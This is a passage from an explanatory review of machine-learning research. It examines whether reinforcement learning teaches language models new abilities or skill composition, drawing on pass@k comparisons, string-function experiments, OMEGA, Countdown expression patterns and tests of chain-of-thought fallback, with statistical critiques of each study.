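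The table shows how many questions each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt where search was available. The last two columns compare reinforcement learning with the base model.

| Questions | Base | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
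| two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the sequential questions, the base model scored slightly higher with one attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. The trained model overtook it at around four attempts, and its lead grew to four questions by 64 attempts. This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gave the agent new abilities on tasks that require combining searches in sequence.

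The numbers are too small for that conclusion. Suppose two versions of a model both solve a certain question on 1% of attempts. In 64 attempts each, there is about a 25% chance that only the second version will solve it, and the same chance that only the first will. Questions can therefore change hands without any change in ability. If training made no difference, each question that changed hands would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1, in either direction, is

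- 2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ ≈ 0.22.

A split like this would happen by chance more than one time in five. The mathematics results also suggest how noisy the scores are. The imitation model solved five more mathematics problems than the base model, even though none of the training questions were about mathematics. Pooling the two kinds of search question gives 10 gains and 2 losses, a split that would happen by chance with a probability of about 0.04. That is some evidence that the training helped with search questions, but not that it helped more with sequential ones, since the gains and losses were the same for both kinds.

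The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is clearer. On the sequential questions, reinforcement learning solved nine that imitation did not, and imitation solved one that reinforcement learning did not. The probability of so uneven a split is

- 2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.02.

But this doesn't show that reinforcement learning went beyond the base model, because part of the gap comes from imitation's lower score. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gap to the type of training, since both versions used the same 200 questions, but the amount of training also differed greatly. Imitation had one worked example per question and took about 12 minutes, while reinforcement learning made 16,000 attempts over about 55 hours. Imitation also made the agent's searches less varied. In 64 attempts at each question, the agent used an average of about 15 different search sequences, compared with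 40 for the base model. This loss of variety alone could have made it miss some rare successes.

These questions also don't test the combination of searches very well. The base model solved 67 of the 100 sequential questions when allowed one search, and 77 when allowed five. Each question came with ten paragraphs to search, so one search may often have found the answer directly, or the model may have guessed or known the rest. Reinforcement learning was ahead by six questions with no searches, and by four with either one or five. If it had taught the agent to combine searches, its lead should have grown when the agent could make more than one.

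Zhai and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their results by simulating 64 new attempts per question at the success rates they had observed. But a question with no successes has an observed rate of zero, so the simulated model can never solve it, and the simulated number of solved questions can't exceed the actual number. For the sequential questions, the simulation gave a 95% range of 74 to 80 for reinforcement learning, which excludes the actual result of 81. The method therefore can't show whether the base model failed on the five gained questions by bad luck.

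The results also come from one training run per method and one temperature setting. A version saved shortly before the end of reinforcement learning solved 78 of the sequential questions, one more than the base model. Zhai and colleagues describe the change as reweighting, meaning that training made some of the base model's existing strategies more likely. They list larger models and other temperatures as the next things to test.

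### Why nobody can observe "never"

Zhai and colleagues define a new ability as one that the base model would not show however many attempts it had. No experiment can confirm that an ability is new in this sense, because every experiment stops after some number of attempts. On the sequential questions, the base model was still solving four or five more questions each time the number of attempts doubled, so it would probably have solved more with another 64 attempts. In a study of internal features, described later, the base model solved all 29 supposedly new problems.

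Almost no behaviour would meet this definition, since language models rarely give an answer zero probability. Some sampling methods remove the least likely words at each step, which can make an answer impossible. That limit comes from the sampling method, so a different setting could make the answer possible again.

A sampling test can put an upper limit on how often the base model succeeds. To show with 95% confidence that its success rate is below r, researchers need about 3/r failures in a row. For a rate of one in a million, that means about three million attempts at a single problem. A much smaller test can still show that training made a large difference. If the base model fails all 64 attempts and the adapted policy succeeds 90% of the time, training has probably raised the success rate at least twentyfold.

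It also helps to compare the base model's success rate with the number of training attempts. If the base model showed a behaviour once in 100,000 attempts, Zhai and colleagues' 16,000 attempts would probably have contained no example to reward, and training would have had to reach the behaviour by one of the indirect routes described earlier. If the rate were 1%, training would have had plenty of examples from the start.

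All the pass@k results here come from tasks that a program can check. With human judges, 64 attempts at each of 100 tasks would take 6,400 judgements for every model, and even rare mistakes would be a serious problem. If judges wrongly approve 1% of failed attempts, there is a 92% chance that they will approve at least one of 256 attempts by a base model that can't do the task at all. A reward model used in place of the judges would have the same weakness. Researchers could reduce these errors by having several people recheck every approved attempt, which would take little extra work if the base model rarely succeeds.

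## Does rewarding some combinations teach a system to combine skills in general?

Nobody has a full list of the skills a language model learns in pretraining, so it is hard to prove that a combination of skills is new to it. Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing or inventing the skills themselves. They train a model on several skills one at a time, reward it for some combinations and test it on others.

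These experiments all use automatic rewards, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a model rewarded for combining two functions could then combine three or four others. In several more, models that had practised each skill separately still failed on problems that needed two of them. Differences in what was rewarded, and in how often the model already succeeded when the rewards began, explain most of the conflict.

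### Twenty-five string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 small functions that each change a string of letters, and gave them meaningless names so that a model could not guess what they did. func_16 removes any letter that repeats the one before it, and func_15 puts brackets around each character. The order matters. Applying func_16 to "aab" and then func_15 gives «a»«b», while the reverse order gives «a»«a»«b».

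The team first taught all 25 functions separately to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model solved single-function problems with the definitions in its prompt. The team kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions so that the model would have to remember what each function name meant, and fine-tuned it on about 116,000 of these examples.

They then divided the functions into two sets. They trained the model with reinforcement learning on only one set, giving a reward of 1 for the right final string and 0 for anything else, and tested it only on the other. The model had practised every test function alone but had never earned a reward for combining it with anything. This split is harder than holding out a few pairs, because the model has no rewarded combinations of the test functions to blend. SCAN's "jump" test, which early recurrent networks failed, had a similar form.

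The results depended on which problems earned rewards and on the training method:

| Training after the single functions | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |
| rejection fine-tuning on two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |

Training on a mixture of single functions and pairs worked about as well as training on pairs alone, with accuracy of around 30% on combinations of three functions. Both also raised accuracy on combinations of four from 1% to about 15%.

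The model rewarded only for single functions solved about 90% of single-function problems. If it could have combined the functions freely, it would have solved about 0.9² = 81% of the two-function problems, so poor recall of the functions can't explain its failure on those problems. Practice with single functions did not teach it to combine them. Practice at combining some functions did help with combining others, but in those successful runs, combining was itself rewarded. The experiment therefore shows that a model can extend a rewarded way of combining to new functions and longer chains, but not that the ability to combine emerges from rewards for the parts.

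The extension to longer problems was far from perfect. A model that solves 64% of two-function problems gets each step right about 80% of the time, if the steps fail independently. If it had learned a general rule, it should then solve about 51% of three-function problems (0.8³) and 41% of four-function problems (0.8⁴), well above the actual results. However, each step may also get harder in longer problems, because several functions double the length of the string. Ten letters can become 80 characters after three steps.

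The models' errors support this explanation. Yuan and colleagues used another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to classify the responses to three-function problems. Models trained without reinforcement learning on pairs mostly ignored the combination, for example by computing only one function, or misread how the functions fitted together. The model trained on pairs with reinforcement learning never ignored the combination, and most of its failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

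Some test problems were easier than their depth suggests. One function reverses the order of the words in a string, which leaves a single word unchanged, so a three-function problem that includes it may need only two real steps. Some functions also duplicate each other: two repeat a string, and two rotate it. If the split separated such a pair, a "new" combination could have the same overall effect as a rewarded one. But Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models did well without such overlap, and Llama also wrote out its reasoning, so the overlap is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

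Rejection fine-tuning did much worse on the same two-function problems. One possible reason is that it learns only from successes, while reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely. If a model usually fails by ignoring one of the functions, discouraging that failure could make a large difference. Running reinforcement learning on only the successful attempts would test this.

### Did Llama already know how to combine functions?

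Yuan and colleagues also compared pass@k at each depth, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On problems with one or two functions, the model from before reinforcement learning caught up with more attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. On harder problems, it fell further behind. With five functions, the model trained on single functions and pairs led it by about 4 percentage points at one attempt and about 25 at 1,024. The model rewarded only for single functions had almost no such lead.

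Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed gains of this kind because they used problems that the base model could already solve. Their curves are good evidence that reinforcement learning made the model much better at combining functions than it was after learning the single functions. They are weaker evidence that it became better than the original Llama, which may have already learned to combine functions from the computer code in its pretraining, where one function is often applied to the output of another. Fine-tuning on 116,000 single-function examples may then have taught the model to work out one function and stop. In that case, the later rewards partly restored an ability that the fine-tuning had suppressed. Testing the original model on combined problems, with the definitions in the prompt, would show how well it could combine functions before fine-tuning.

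The team's test of transfer to another task gives some support to this suspicion. In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target, such as 32 + 42 = 74. A model trained only on the string task failed completely at Countdown, even after earning rewards for combining string functions. A model of this kind can normally add and subtract two-digit numbers, so the string training probably made it worse at using arithmetic it already knew.

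Another version had learned both the string functions and the basic Countdown skills before reinforcement learning, and at that point it solved about 17% of Countdown puzzles with three numbers. Rewards for single string functions raised this to about 20%, and rewards that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35%. No version earned rewards on Countdown itself. With four numbers, the version rewarded for pairs solved about 6% of puzzles, and the others solved almost none.

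Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of combining, which it could use on any task whose basic skills it knew. But the two tasks require different kinds of combining. A string problem states which functions to apply and in what order, while a Countdown player must search for a suitable expression. The model may have carried over only a habit of working through several steps before answering. Rewarding it for a long task that uses one skill, such as applying a single function to a very long string, would help distinguish that habit from a skill of combining.

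### Rewarding the skills separately

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for mathematical skills one at a time, then tested it on problems that needed two together. They trained the model on 1,000 problems for each pair of skills. Some of the separate skills improved greatly. For instance, accuracy on one kind of question about rotated polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. Gains on the combined problems were mostly around 6 points or less.

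Yuan and colleagues point out that this training never rewarded combining, and their own single-function training failed in the same way. *OMEGA*'s problems are also harder than simple sequences of known steps. In one case, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the real roots of polynomials. The test then asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

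- f(x) = x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1);
- g(x) = x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4).

The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that looked for a real root shared by both polynomials would find none. To solve the problem, a model has to extend the idea of a common divisor to polynomials. The training supplies no rule for combining the two skills, so this problem does not meet Fu and Liu's conditions for a fair test of compositional generalisation. Sun and colleagues deliberately left out problems that a model could solve by applying the two skills in turn, so their result is only weak evidence about simpler combinations.

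Weak individual skills may also have held the model back, since one pattern-matching skill improved only from 6% to 22%. For the two pairs of skills that combined best, accuracy on the combined problems rose by 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing one of the skills in training with a related one reduced these gains, and replacing both often removed them. Sun and colleagues conclude that rewards can help a model combine closely related skills. But they chose these pairs because the gains were large, so luck may account for some of the difference.

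*OMEGA* also tests whether a model can find a new strategy when the one it practised becomes impractical. In training, the model counts the five-letter words it can make from a limited supply of letters by working through cases. In the test, it must count the words of length n it can make from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The quick method is to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

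Accuracy on problems like this stayed near zero in most settings. The one clear improvement, of 10 points, came from easy cases that the familiar method could still solve. On matrix-rank problems, accuracy fell from 70% to 40%. Training had rewarded only the familiar method, which may have made the model less likely to try anything else.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the plain sequences that *OMEGA* leaves out. It uses data structures, which are standard ways for a program to store information, such as lists and trees. One version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct earned rewards for single insertions and deletions, and another for sequences of them. For example, with positions counted from zero, a sequence might start with the list [1, 2, 3], insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5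 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3].

Training on single operations often improved those operations but did not reliably help with sequences. Training on sequences greatly improved the sequences and maintained or improved performance on single operations. The team found the same asymmetry in Olmo 3 and Llama models and in a small trial with requests that required one or several calls to software tools.

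Both versions had the same number of training steps, but each training sequence contained five to ten operations, so the version trained on sequences practised the operations much more. This extra practice can't easily explain the results on the hardest test, in which the model had to build a tree by splitting a list of numbers into sections, summarising each section and merging the summaries. Every version was nearly perfect at the separate skills, but the score of the one trained on them separately fell to almost zero on the whole task as the lists grew.

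Small errors can cause such a collapse even in a model that knows how to combine the steps. In the team's scheme, building the tree for n numbers takes 5n − 3 operations, which is 47 for 10 numbers and 147 for 30. If each operation succeeds 99% of the time, the model will finish correctly on

- 0.99⁴⁷ ≈ 62% of attempts with 10 numbers;
- 0.99¹⁴⁷ ≈ 23% with 30.

At 98% accuracy per operation, these figures fall to 39% and 5%. Low accuracy on long problems therefore doesn't by itself show that a model can't combine its skills.

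He and colleagues also derive a limit on how often a model can fail at sequences, given its error rate ε on single operations:

- P(failure) ≤ C · ε.

C measures how well practice on single operations covers the situations that arise in a sequence. Each situation has a ratio, which is the average number of times it comes up in a correct run divided by its share of the practice problems. C is the largest of these ratios, and for a sequence of T steps it is at least T. With ten steps, perfectly matched practice and an error rate of 1%, the model will fail at most 10% of the time. But if a situation, such as a deletion immediately after an insertion, arises once in every run and makes up only one in 1,000 practice problems, C is at least 1,000 and the formula guarantees nothing.

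Generalising from sequences to single operations is easier than the reverse. If a model can't recover from a wrong first step, its error rate on first steps can't exceed its failure rate on whole sequences. So if it is good at sequences, it must also be good at the single operations that begin them. This explains why the asymmetry can arise, but a worst-case limit does not predict its size.

### When imitation has to come first

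Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found in *Select and Improve* that rewarding combinations helped only if the model had already imitated some examples of combining.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with 11 numbers, in which sums wrap round after 10 in the way that hours on a clock wrap round after 12. Each problem replaced the numbers with symbols, so the model could not rely on memorised sums. In combined problems, the answer to one part was needed for the next. In ordinary numerals, a two-part problem might be:

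1. Multiplying an unknown number by 5 gives 5. What is the number?
2. Adding that number to a second unknown gives 1. What is the second unknown?

The answers are 1 and 0.

One version of the model was trained to imitate worked solutions to both ordinary and two-part problems, and another to imitate only the ordinary ones. Both were then trained with rewards on problems with three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part solutions improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all, even though it had the separate skills.

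Krishnamurthy and colleagues explain this with a related experiment on two ways of solving a problem. Working forwards suits problems that give the starting number and ask for the result, and working backwards suits the reverse. Some models first learned to imitate one method and others learned to imitate both, on problems with two to five steps. The models then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps. The table shows accuracy on these longer problems.

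| Method imitated | Question | Before rewards | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| forwards | find the result | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| forwards | find the start | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| backwards | find the result | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| backwards | find the start | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| both | find the result | 64.3% | 97.1% |
| both | find the start | 27.1% | 94.1% |

A random guess is right one time in 11, or about 9%. Models with only one method stayed close to this level on questions that did not suit that method, and none discovered the other method. Models with both methods quickly learned which to use for each question, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call strategy selection. Rewards also made models better at carrying out a method they already had, which the team calls strategy improvement. This required harder problems, since rewarding single-method models on problems of the lengths they had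 already imitated slightly lowered their accuracy.

On this account, combining skills is another strategy that rewards can improve but not create. The team acknowledges that this conflicts with the string experiment, in which Llama had imitated only single functions before the rewards began.

The difference might instead come from how hard the first rewarded problems were. Llama began with two-function problems and made 16 attempts at each. At a success rate of 15%, at least one of 16 attempts succeeds about 93% of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems of at least three parts and used eight attempts, so real successes may have been very rare. Lucky guesses would have been common, because with 11 possible answers, eight random guesses include a correct one about 53% of the time. The version without two-part examples may therefore have earned most of its rewards by luck,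 which would teach it little about combining. Llama had to produce a string, which is far harder to guess, so almost all of its rewards would have been for real solutions.

Qu's experiment with five-digit strings also fits this explanation, since the only model that improved was the one that had already solved a few training problems before the rewards began.

Imitation can supply those early successes. Fu and Liu used SCAN and three other standard tests of compositional generalisation, in which models turn sentences into commands or database queries. Reinforcement learning from the start was unstable, so they first trained the models to imitate correct answers to the training combinations. Rewards then modestly improved accuracy on new combinations. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 71.5% on one SCAN test and from 11.9% to 18.5% on another, which required longer sequences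 than those in training.

Fu and Liu also found that when models trained only by imitation made mistakes on new combinations, they often repeated familiar structures, as a system that relies on retrieval would. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency, but its advantage was mainly on the first attempt. The models trained by imitation did about as well when they had more attempts. Here, rewards seem mostly to have made the models more likely to produce correct combinations that they could already produce.

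### Chaining ordinary mathematics problems

The method also works with existing problems that were not written for such an experiment. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) linked mathematics problems so that a model had to solve one before it could solve the next. In one example, X is the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, so X is 7. The new version replaces the number 1 in the next problem with Y, which it defines as 6 less than X.

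The team trained four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and tested them on chains of three problems. Models rewarded only on single problems solved 40% to 70% of the chains. Models trained on chains of two solved 69% to 80%. As with the string functions, training on two steps improved performance on three.

However, these models could already chain mathematics problems fairly well, whereas Llama had solved only about 5% of the three-function string problems before it was rewarded for combining. Ordinary mathematics problems often take several dependent steps, so pretraining and rewards on single problems would both have given the models practice at combining. Training on the chains probably strengthened an ability they already had.

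Training on chains of problems also helped with ordinary problems. With the same number of training problems, the smallest model averaged 30.3% across six benchmarks after training on chains, compared with 28.1% after ordinary training. It averaged 24.8% after training on pairs of unlinked problems, and 28.0% when the answer to the first problem was supplied. Having to work out the first answer and use it therefore mattered.

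This doesn't necessarily mean the models became better at combining skills in general. Linking two problems makes them harder, and harder problems can be more useful for training. During ordinary training, the smallest model soon got about 75% of the problems right on every attempt, so it had nothing left to learn from them. Comparing training on linked problems with training on equally hard single problems would show how much of the benefit comes from combining.

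### Why the results differ

The experiments used different models, gave them different experience of combining and rewarded different things.

| Experiment | Model | Combining before the rewards | What earned rewards | Effect on combined problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | code in pretraining | single functions | almost none |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | code in pretraining | pairs of functions | large, including longer chains |
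| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | general mathematics | separate skills | small or none |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 4B and others | some success on sequences | single operations | small or none |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 4B and others | some success on sequences | sequences | large, including longer ones |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | no two-part examples | three to five parts | none |
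| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | two-part examples | three to five parts | large |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3 4B to 30B | general mathematics | chains of two | large on chains of three |
| Fu and Liu | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | many imitated combinations | training combinations | modest |

Most of the pattern can be explained by what was rewarded. Rewarding separate skills did little for combined problems in any of these experiments, despite their different tasks and models. Rewarding combinations usually helped with other combinations of the same kind. Almost all the successes were on problems where the result of one step feeds into the next, with new parts or more steps than in training. Countdown is the main evidence that practising one kind of combination helps with another, but that result might come from a habit of working for longer.

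It is still unclear why rewarding combinations failed in one of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' two versions. Prior examples, the difficulty of the first rewarded problems, the chance of lucky guesses and the size of the model could all have contributed. Their model was less than a fifth the size of Llama and, unlike Yuan and colleagues, they penalised it for moving away from the starting model.

The comparison that would settle this uses one model and one task, with skills taught separately and answers that are almost impossible to guess. Researchers would train four versions:

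| | Rewards start with two parts | Rewards start with three parts |
|---|---|---|
| no two-part examples | version A | version B |
| imitates two-part examples | version C | version D |

If imitation is essential, versions A and B will both fail. If the model only needs early successes, version A will learn to combine while version B may not. The researchers should count real successes before the rewards begin, to check that version A has some to learn from. They should also invent the notation for combining, because a model that has read a lot of code may already understand nested functions. Repeating the comparison with a larger model would show how much the results depend on model size.

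### What human judges might change

None of these experiments used human judges, so their effect can only be inferred. Judges could make it easier for a system to start learning by rewarding partial progress, as they did with Hopper's backflip. If a model correctly applies two functions out of three, a program that checks only the final string gives no reward, but a judge who reads the working might prefer that attempt to one that applies only one function correctly.

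Fu and Liu tried an automatic form of partial credit that gave some reward for including the right parts and some for arranging them in the right pattern. Overall, it did about as well as a reward for exact answers. But their models had already imitated many combinations, so they may have needed partial credit less than a model that starts with no successes.

People would also make mistakes that a program does not. Checking five functions on a long string is tedious, so a judge could easily approve an answer that has the right parts in the wrong order. A reward model trained on those judgments could learn the same mistake. If it only added up a score for each function, it would score func_15 followed by func_16 the same as the reverse order, and its rewards would not teach the policy the difference.

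Human feedback on ordinary requests probably rewards many combinations of skills without anyone planning it. For example, a request to summarise a French article in three bullet points calls for translating, summarising and formatting. If human feedback works like automatic rewards in this respect, approving such answers should help a system with other requests that combine skills in a similar way. To test this, researchers would need to record which combinations the judges saw and keep others out of the feedback data.

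## Has the system built a new structure or repeated an old one more often?

A model rewarded for applying two string functions in turn may solve a three-function problem by repeating the same kind of step once more. It applies the next function to the latest string until no functions are left. This ability is useful, and tests of productivity often measure it, but it doesn't require the model to arrange the steps in a new way.

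In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) therefore distinguish length generalisation from structural generalisation, which they call compositional generalisation. Length generalisation means solving larger problems than those in training. Structural generalisation means solving problems of a familiar size that need an arrangement of steps missing from training. They object that several earlier studies, including Yuan and colleagues', varied only the length. That is fair for the problems with three or more string functions, but the problems with two used new functions at a familiar length. Even so, every string problem had the same structure, a simple chain.

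### Turning a solution into a pattern

Countdown, the number puzzle from Yuan and colleagues' transfer test, allows more varied structures. In this version, the player must use every number exactly once to reach the target. Two parts of an expression can each produce a number, and a final operation can combine the results.

Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 8 and 9, the target is 14, and the model answers 8 + (2 × 9) ÷ 3. Park and colleagues convert the answer into a standard pattern:

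1. They draw the expression as a tree. The last operation, the addition, goes at the root, with 8 on one branch and (2 × 9) ÷ 3 on the other.
2. They put equivalent trees into the same form. The order doesn't matter in addition, so the branch with more numbers goes first, giving (2 × 9) ÷ 3 + 8.
3. They drop unnecessary brackets and replace the numbers with letters, which leaves A × B ÷ C + D.

When different ways of writing the same calculation count as one pattern, there are 18 patterns with three numbers, 96 with four, 558 with five and 3,494 with six.

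Ordinary puzzle generators produce far too many addition puzzles. They pick a tree, operators and numbers at random, and usually keep the result if it is a whole number from 1 to 99. A generator can reach A + B + C + D in 120 ways (24 orders of the numbers times 5 trees), but A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one. Adding or subtracting random numbers also gives an allowed result about half the time, compared with about 5% for multiplying or dividing. In a sample of 10,000 puzzles from an existing dataset, 18 of the 114 patterns with three or four numbers solved none of the puzzles. A model could do well on such a dataset while being poor at anything but addition and subtraction.

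To remove this bias, Park and colleagues chose the pattern first and then drew numbers to fit it, aiming for 4,000 puzzles per pattern. Fifteen patterns fell short of that target, but the dataset was much more even. It was also better for training, as a model trained on the older dataset failed to learn most of the four-number patterns reliably.

### Longer puzzles

The team trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on puzzles with three or four numbers. They used an automatic reward of 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer and another 0.9 for a correct one. The table shows pass@32 on longer puzzles before and after training.

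| Parameters | Five numbers, before | Five numbers, after | Six numbers, before | Six numbers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 2% | 68% | 1% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 3% | 68% | 0% | 45% |
| 7 billion | 8% | 75% | 2% | 45% |

The models were much less reliable than these figures suggest. On average, they solved five-number puzzles in 36% to 46% of attempts and six-number puzzles in 10% to 18%. The six-number results come from one training run per model, and the largest model's results come from versions saved just before its training reward began to fall.

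A model can often solve a five-number puzzle by turning it into a familiar four-number one, so solving it is weaker evidence of a new structure than it seems, even though no five-number pattern appeared in training. For example, if the model has to make 50 from five numbers that include an 8, it can try to make 42 from the other four and then add the 8, which repeats a step it knows.

Some long puzzles built from a deeply nested pattern will also have a simple solution, because five numbers can fill 558 patterns in up to 120 orders each, which gives as many as 66,960 expressions. Pass@32 gives the same credit for either solution.

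### Removing a structure from training

For the structural test, Park and colleagues removed A/B + C from the training data, along with 14 related four-number patterns. Six of these, such as (A/B + C) × D, contain A/B + C directly. The other eight reduce to A/B + C once the player calculates one part. For example, calculating B − C in A/(B − C) + D gives a single number, which leaves a division followed by an addition.

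They then gave the smallest model 1,024 attempts at each test puzzle, before and after training. With ten puzzles for each pattern, that makes 10,240 attempts per pattern. For six of the 15 patterns, the table shows how often the model correctly used the pattern on the puzzles built from it.

| Held-out pattern | Correct uses before training | Correct uses after training |
|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 127 | 5,631 |
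| A/B + C/D | 24 | 7,159 |
| A − B/C − D | 27 | 5,078 |
| A/(B + C) + D | 0 | 619 |
| (A/B + C) × D | 4 | 147 |
| (A/B + C)/D | 0 | 21 |

Over all 15 patterns, correct uses rose from 513 to 30,934, or from about 0.3% of attempts to 20%.

Before training, the model already wrote these patterns 28,733 times across the whole test, but fewer than 2% of these were correct uses on the puzzles built from them. It succeeded with A/B + C on 1.2% of attempts, about what guessing would give, since three numbers can form at most 108 expressions. After training, it succeeded on 55%. Training seems to have taught the model when to use a structure it could already write. Park and colleagues say their results are compatible with both strengthening old reasoning and discovering something new.

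The model may still have earned some rewards for the held-out patterns, because the reward depended on whether an expression hit the target, whatever its pattern. For example, a puzzle with the numbers 2, 3 and 6 and the target 6 might be built from (A − B) × C, as (3 − 2) × 6. But 6 ÷ 2 + 3 also solves it, so the model could practise A/B + C on this puzzle even if every puzzle built from that pattern had been removed.

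This probably mattered little for A/B + C. In the test after training, the model wrote that pattern only 74 times, not counting correct uses on the pattern's own puzzles. It is less certain that the effect was small for the four-number patterns. By the same count, the model wrote A/B + C − D nearly 14,000 times, and some of those answers may have been right. If the same happened in training, the right answers would have earned rewards.

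Alternatively, the model may have learned a general way of searching. It could try an expression, work out its value and adjust it if it missed the target. That would help with any pattern the model could write, including those kept out of training. Park and colleagues found that A/B + C appeared before its four-number relatives, and take this as a sign that the model built the larger structures from the smaller one. But a searching model would probably show the same order, because four numbers can form up to 2,304 expressions and three can form only 108.

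In another test, the team trained on a random half of the patterns, and the two smaller models got 68% and 69% of their attempts at four-number puzzles right. Even if they made no mistakes on the patterns they had trained on, they must have got more than a third of their attempts at the rest right. This test is easier than removing a whole family, because a held-out pattern may be similar to one in training. Training on more patterns also seems to help with longer puzzles, since the smallest model's pass@32 on five-number puzzles was 52% with half the patterns and 68% with all of them.

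### Why it matters where the hard part comes

Patterns of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty. The easiest four-number patterns are balanced, with two numbers on each side of the final operation. Patterns with three numbers on one side are harder, especially when those three come on the right.

Language models write from left to right, which may explain the difference. In (A − B/C)/D, the model writes the complicated part first and then the divisor, whereas in A/(B − C/D) it has to write "A/" before it has written any of the complicated divisor. Park and colleagues call this a "lookahead bottleneck". The problem arises with subtraction and division, because a sum or product can always be written with its complicated part first.

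The table shows how often the models were right when they used four-number patterns whose final operation is division.

| Numbers on each side | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| two and two | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| three left, one right | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| one left, three right | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The smallest model did much worse when the hard part was on the right, and the others did slightly worse. With subtraction, though, the largest model did slightly better that way.

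To test their explanation, Park and colleagues had the 3-billion-parameter model write the operation before both of its parts, as in div(add(1, 2), 3). The model then had to plan ahead whether the harder part was on the left or the right, and the difference between the two sides mostly disappeared. This supports the explanation, but there was little difference to remove, because the same-sized model's final scores in ordinary notation had differed by only one or two points.

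A model trained to imitate solutions learned the four-number patterns in the opposite order, starting with those whose hard part is on the right. This was a single run, and the team had to count a pattern as learned at 50% accuracy instead of the usual 80%. Still, if writing from left to right were the whole problem, the imitating model should have had the same difficulty. The orders probably differ because imitation training supplies the solutions, while in reinforcement learning the model has to find them, so it would receive fewer rewards early on for patterns that require planning ahead.

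Leaving out the hardest patterns did not make training easier. When the team removed those with the hard part on the right, all three runs failed, and the model ended up earning only the small reward for formatting.

Park and colleagues also looked at a model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. They studied proofs that split into two parts. The second part was longer in 35% of the examples the model had imitated, but in only 29% of the proofs it wrote after reinforcement learning. They had no copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning, so the imitation stage may have caused some of the change.

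### Repeating the nearest trained answer

In Countdown, a model can check each attempt against the target. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, studied a task without such a check. They trained small language models from scratch on worked examples of two operations, with no human feedback or reward. Substitution replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and shifting moves the first letter to the end. Substitution turns APPL into NCCY, and shifting then gives CCYN.

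In one experiment, the models learned three of the four possible pairs of operations and had to apply the fourth, which was to substitute twice. They always got the first step right, but only 0.01% of their final answers were correct. They followed the most similar pair from training, substituting and then shifting instead of substituting again. Given APPL, a model that does this will answer CCYN when the correct answer is APPL.

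Even the rare correct answers were coincidences, because substitution and shifting give the same result for some strings, such as ANAN. These make up 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%, which is consistent with the models' score.

The same habit can also produce perfect scores. Models trained only on substitution followed by shifting were tested on shifting followed by substitution. Their final answers were all right even though every intermediate step was wrong, because they had carried out the old sequence and the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. When the order did matter, as with shifting a string and writing it backwards, they got every answer wrong.

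Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning imitates patterns from training and becomes fragile outside them. Their test of new pairs only weakly supports this broad claim. When they held out the pair of two substitutions, every training example that began with substitution continued with shifting. A model could therefore ignore the second instruction in those examples without making a mistake in training, just as Yang and colleagues' robot could ignore the word for the plate. Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models trained on a greater variety of sequences and were nearly perfect on new ones.

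The models also quickly learned new pairs when these made up just 0.015% of the data in further training. They may have lacked evidence for the rule more than the capacity to learn it. A few stray examples of a held-out combination could therefore spoil the test.

Models also fell back on familiar answers when the length changed. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on shorter and longer ones, adding or dropping letters to keep their working at the trained length. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on sequences of exactly two operations, both scored perfectly on two operations but almost zero on one and three. However, Yuan and colleagues' Llama model, trained on both single functions and pairs, extended its skill to longer sequences.

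### Fallback in images

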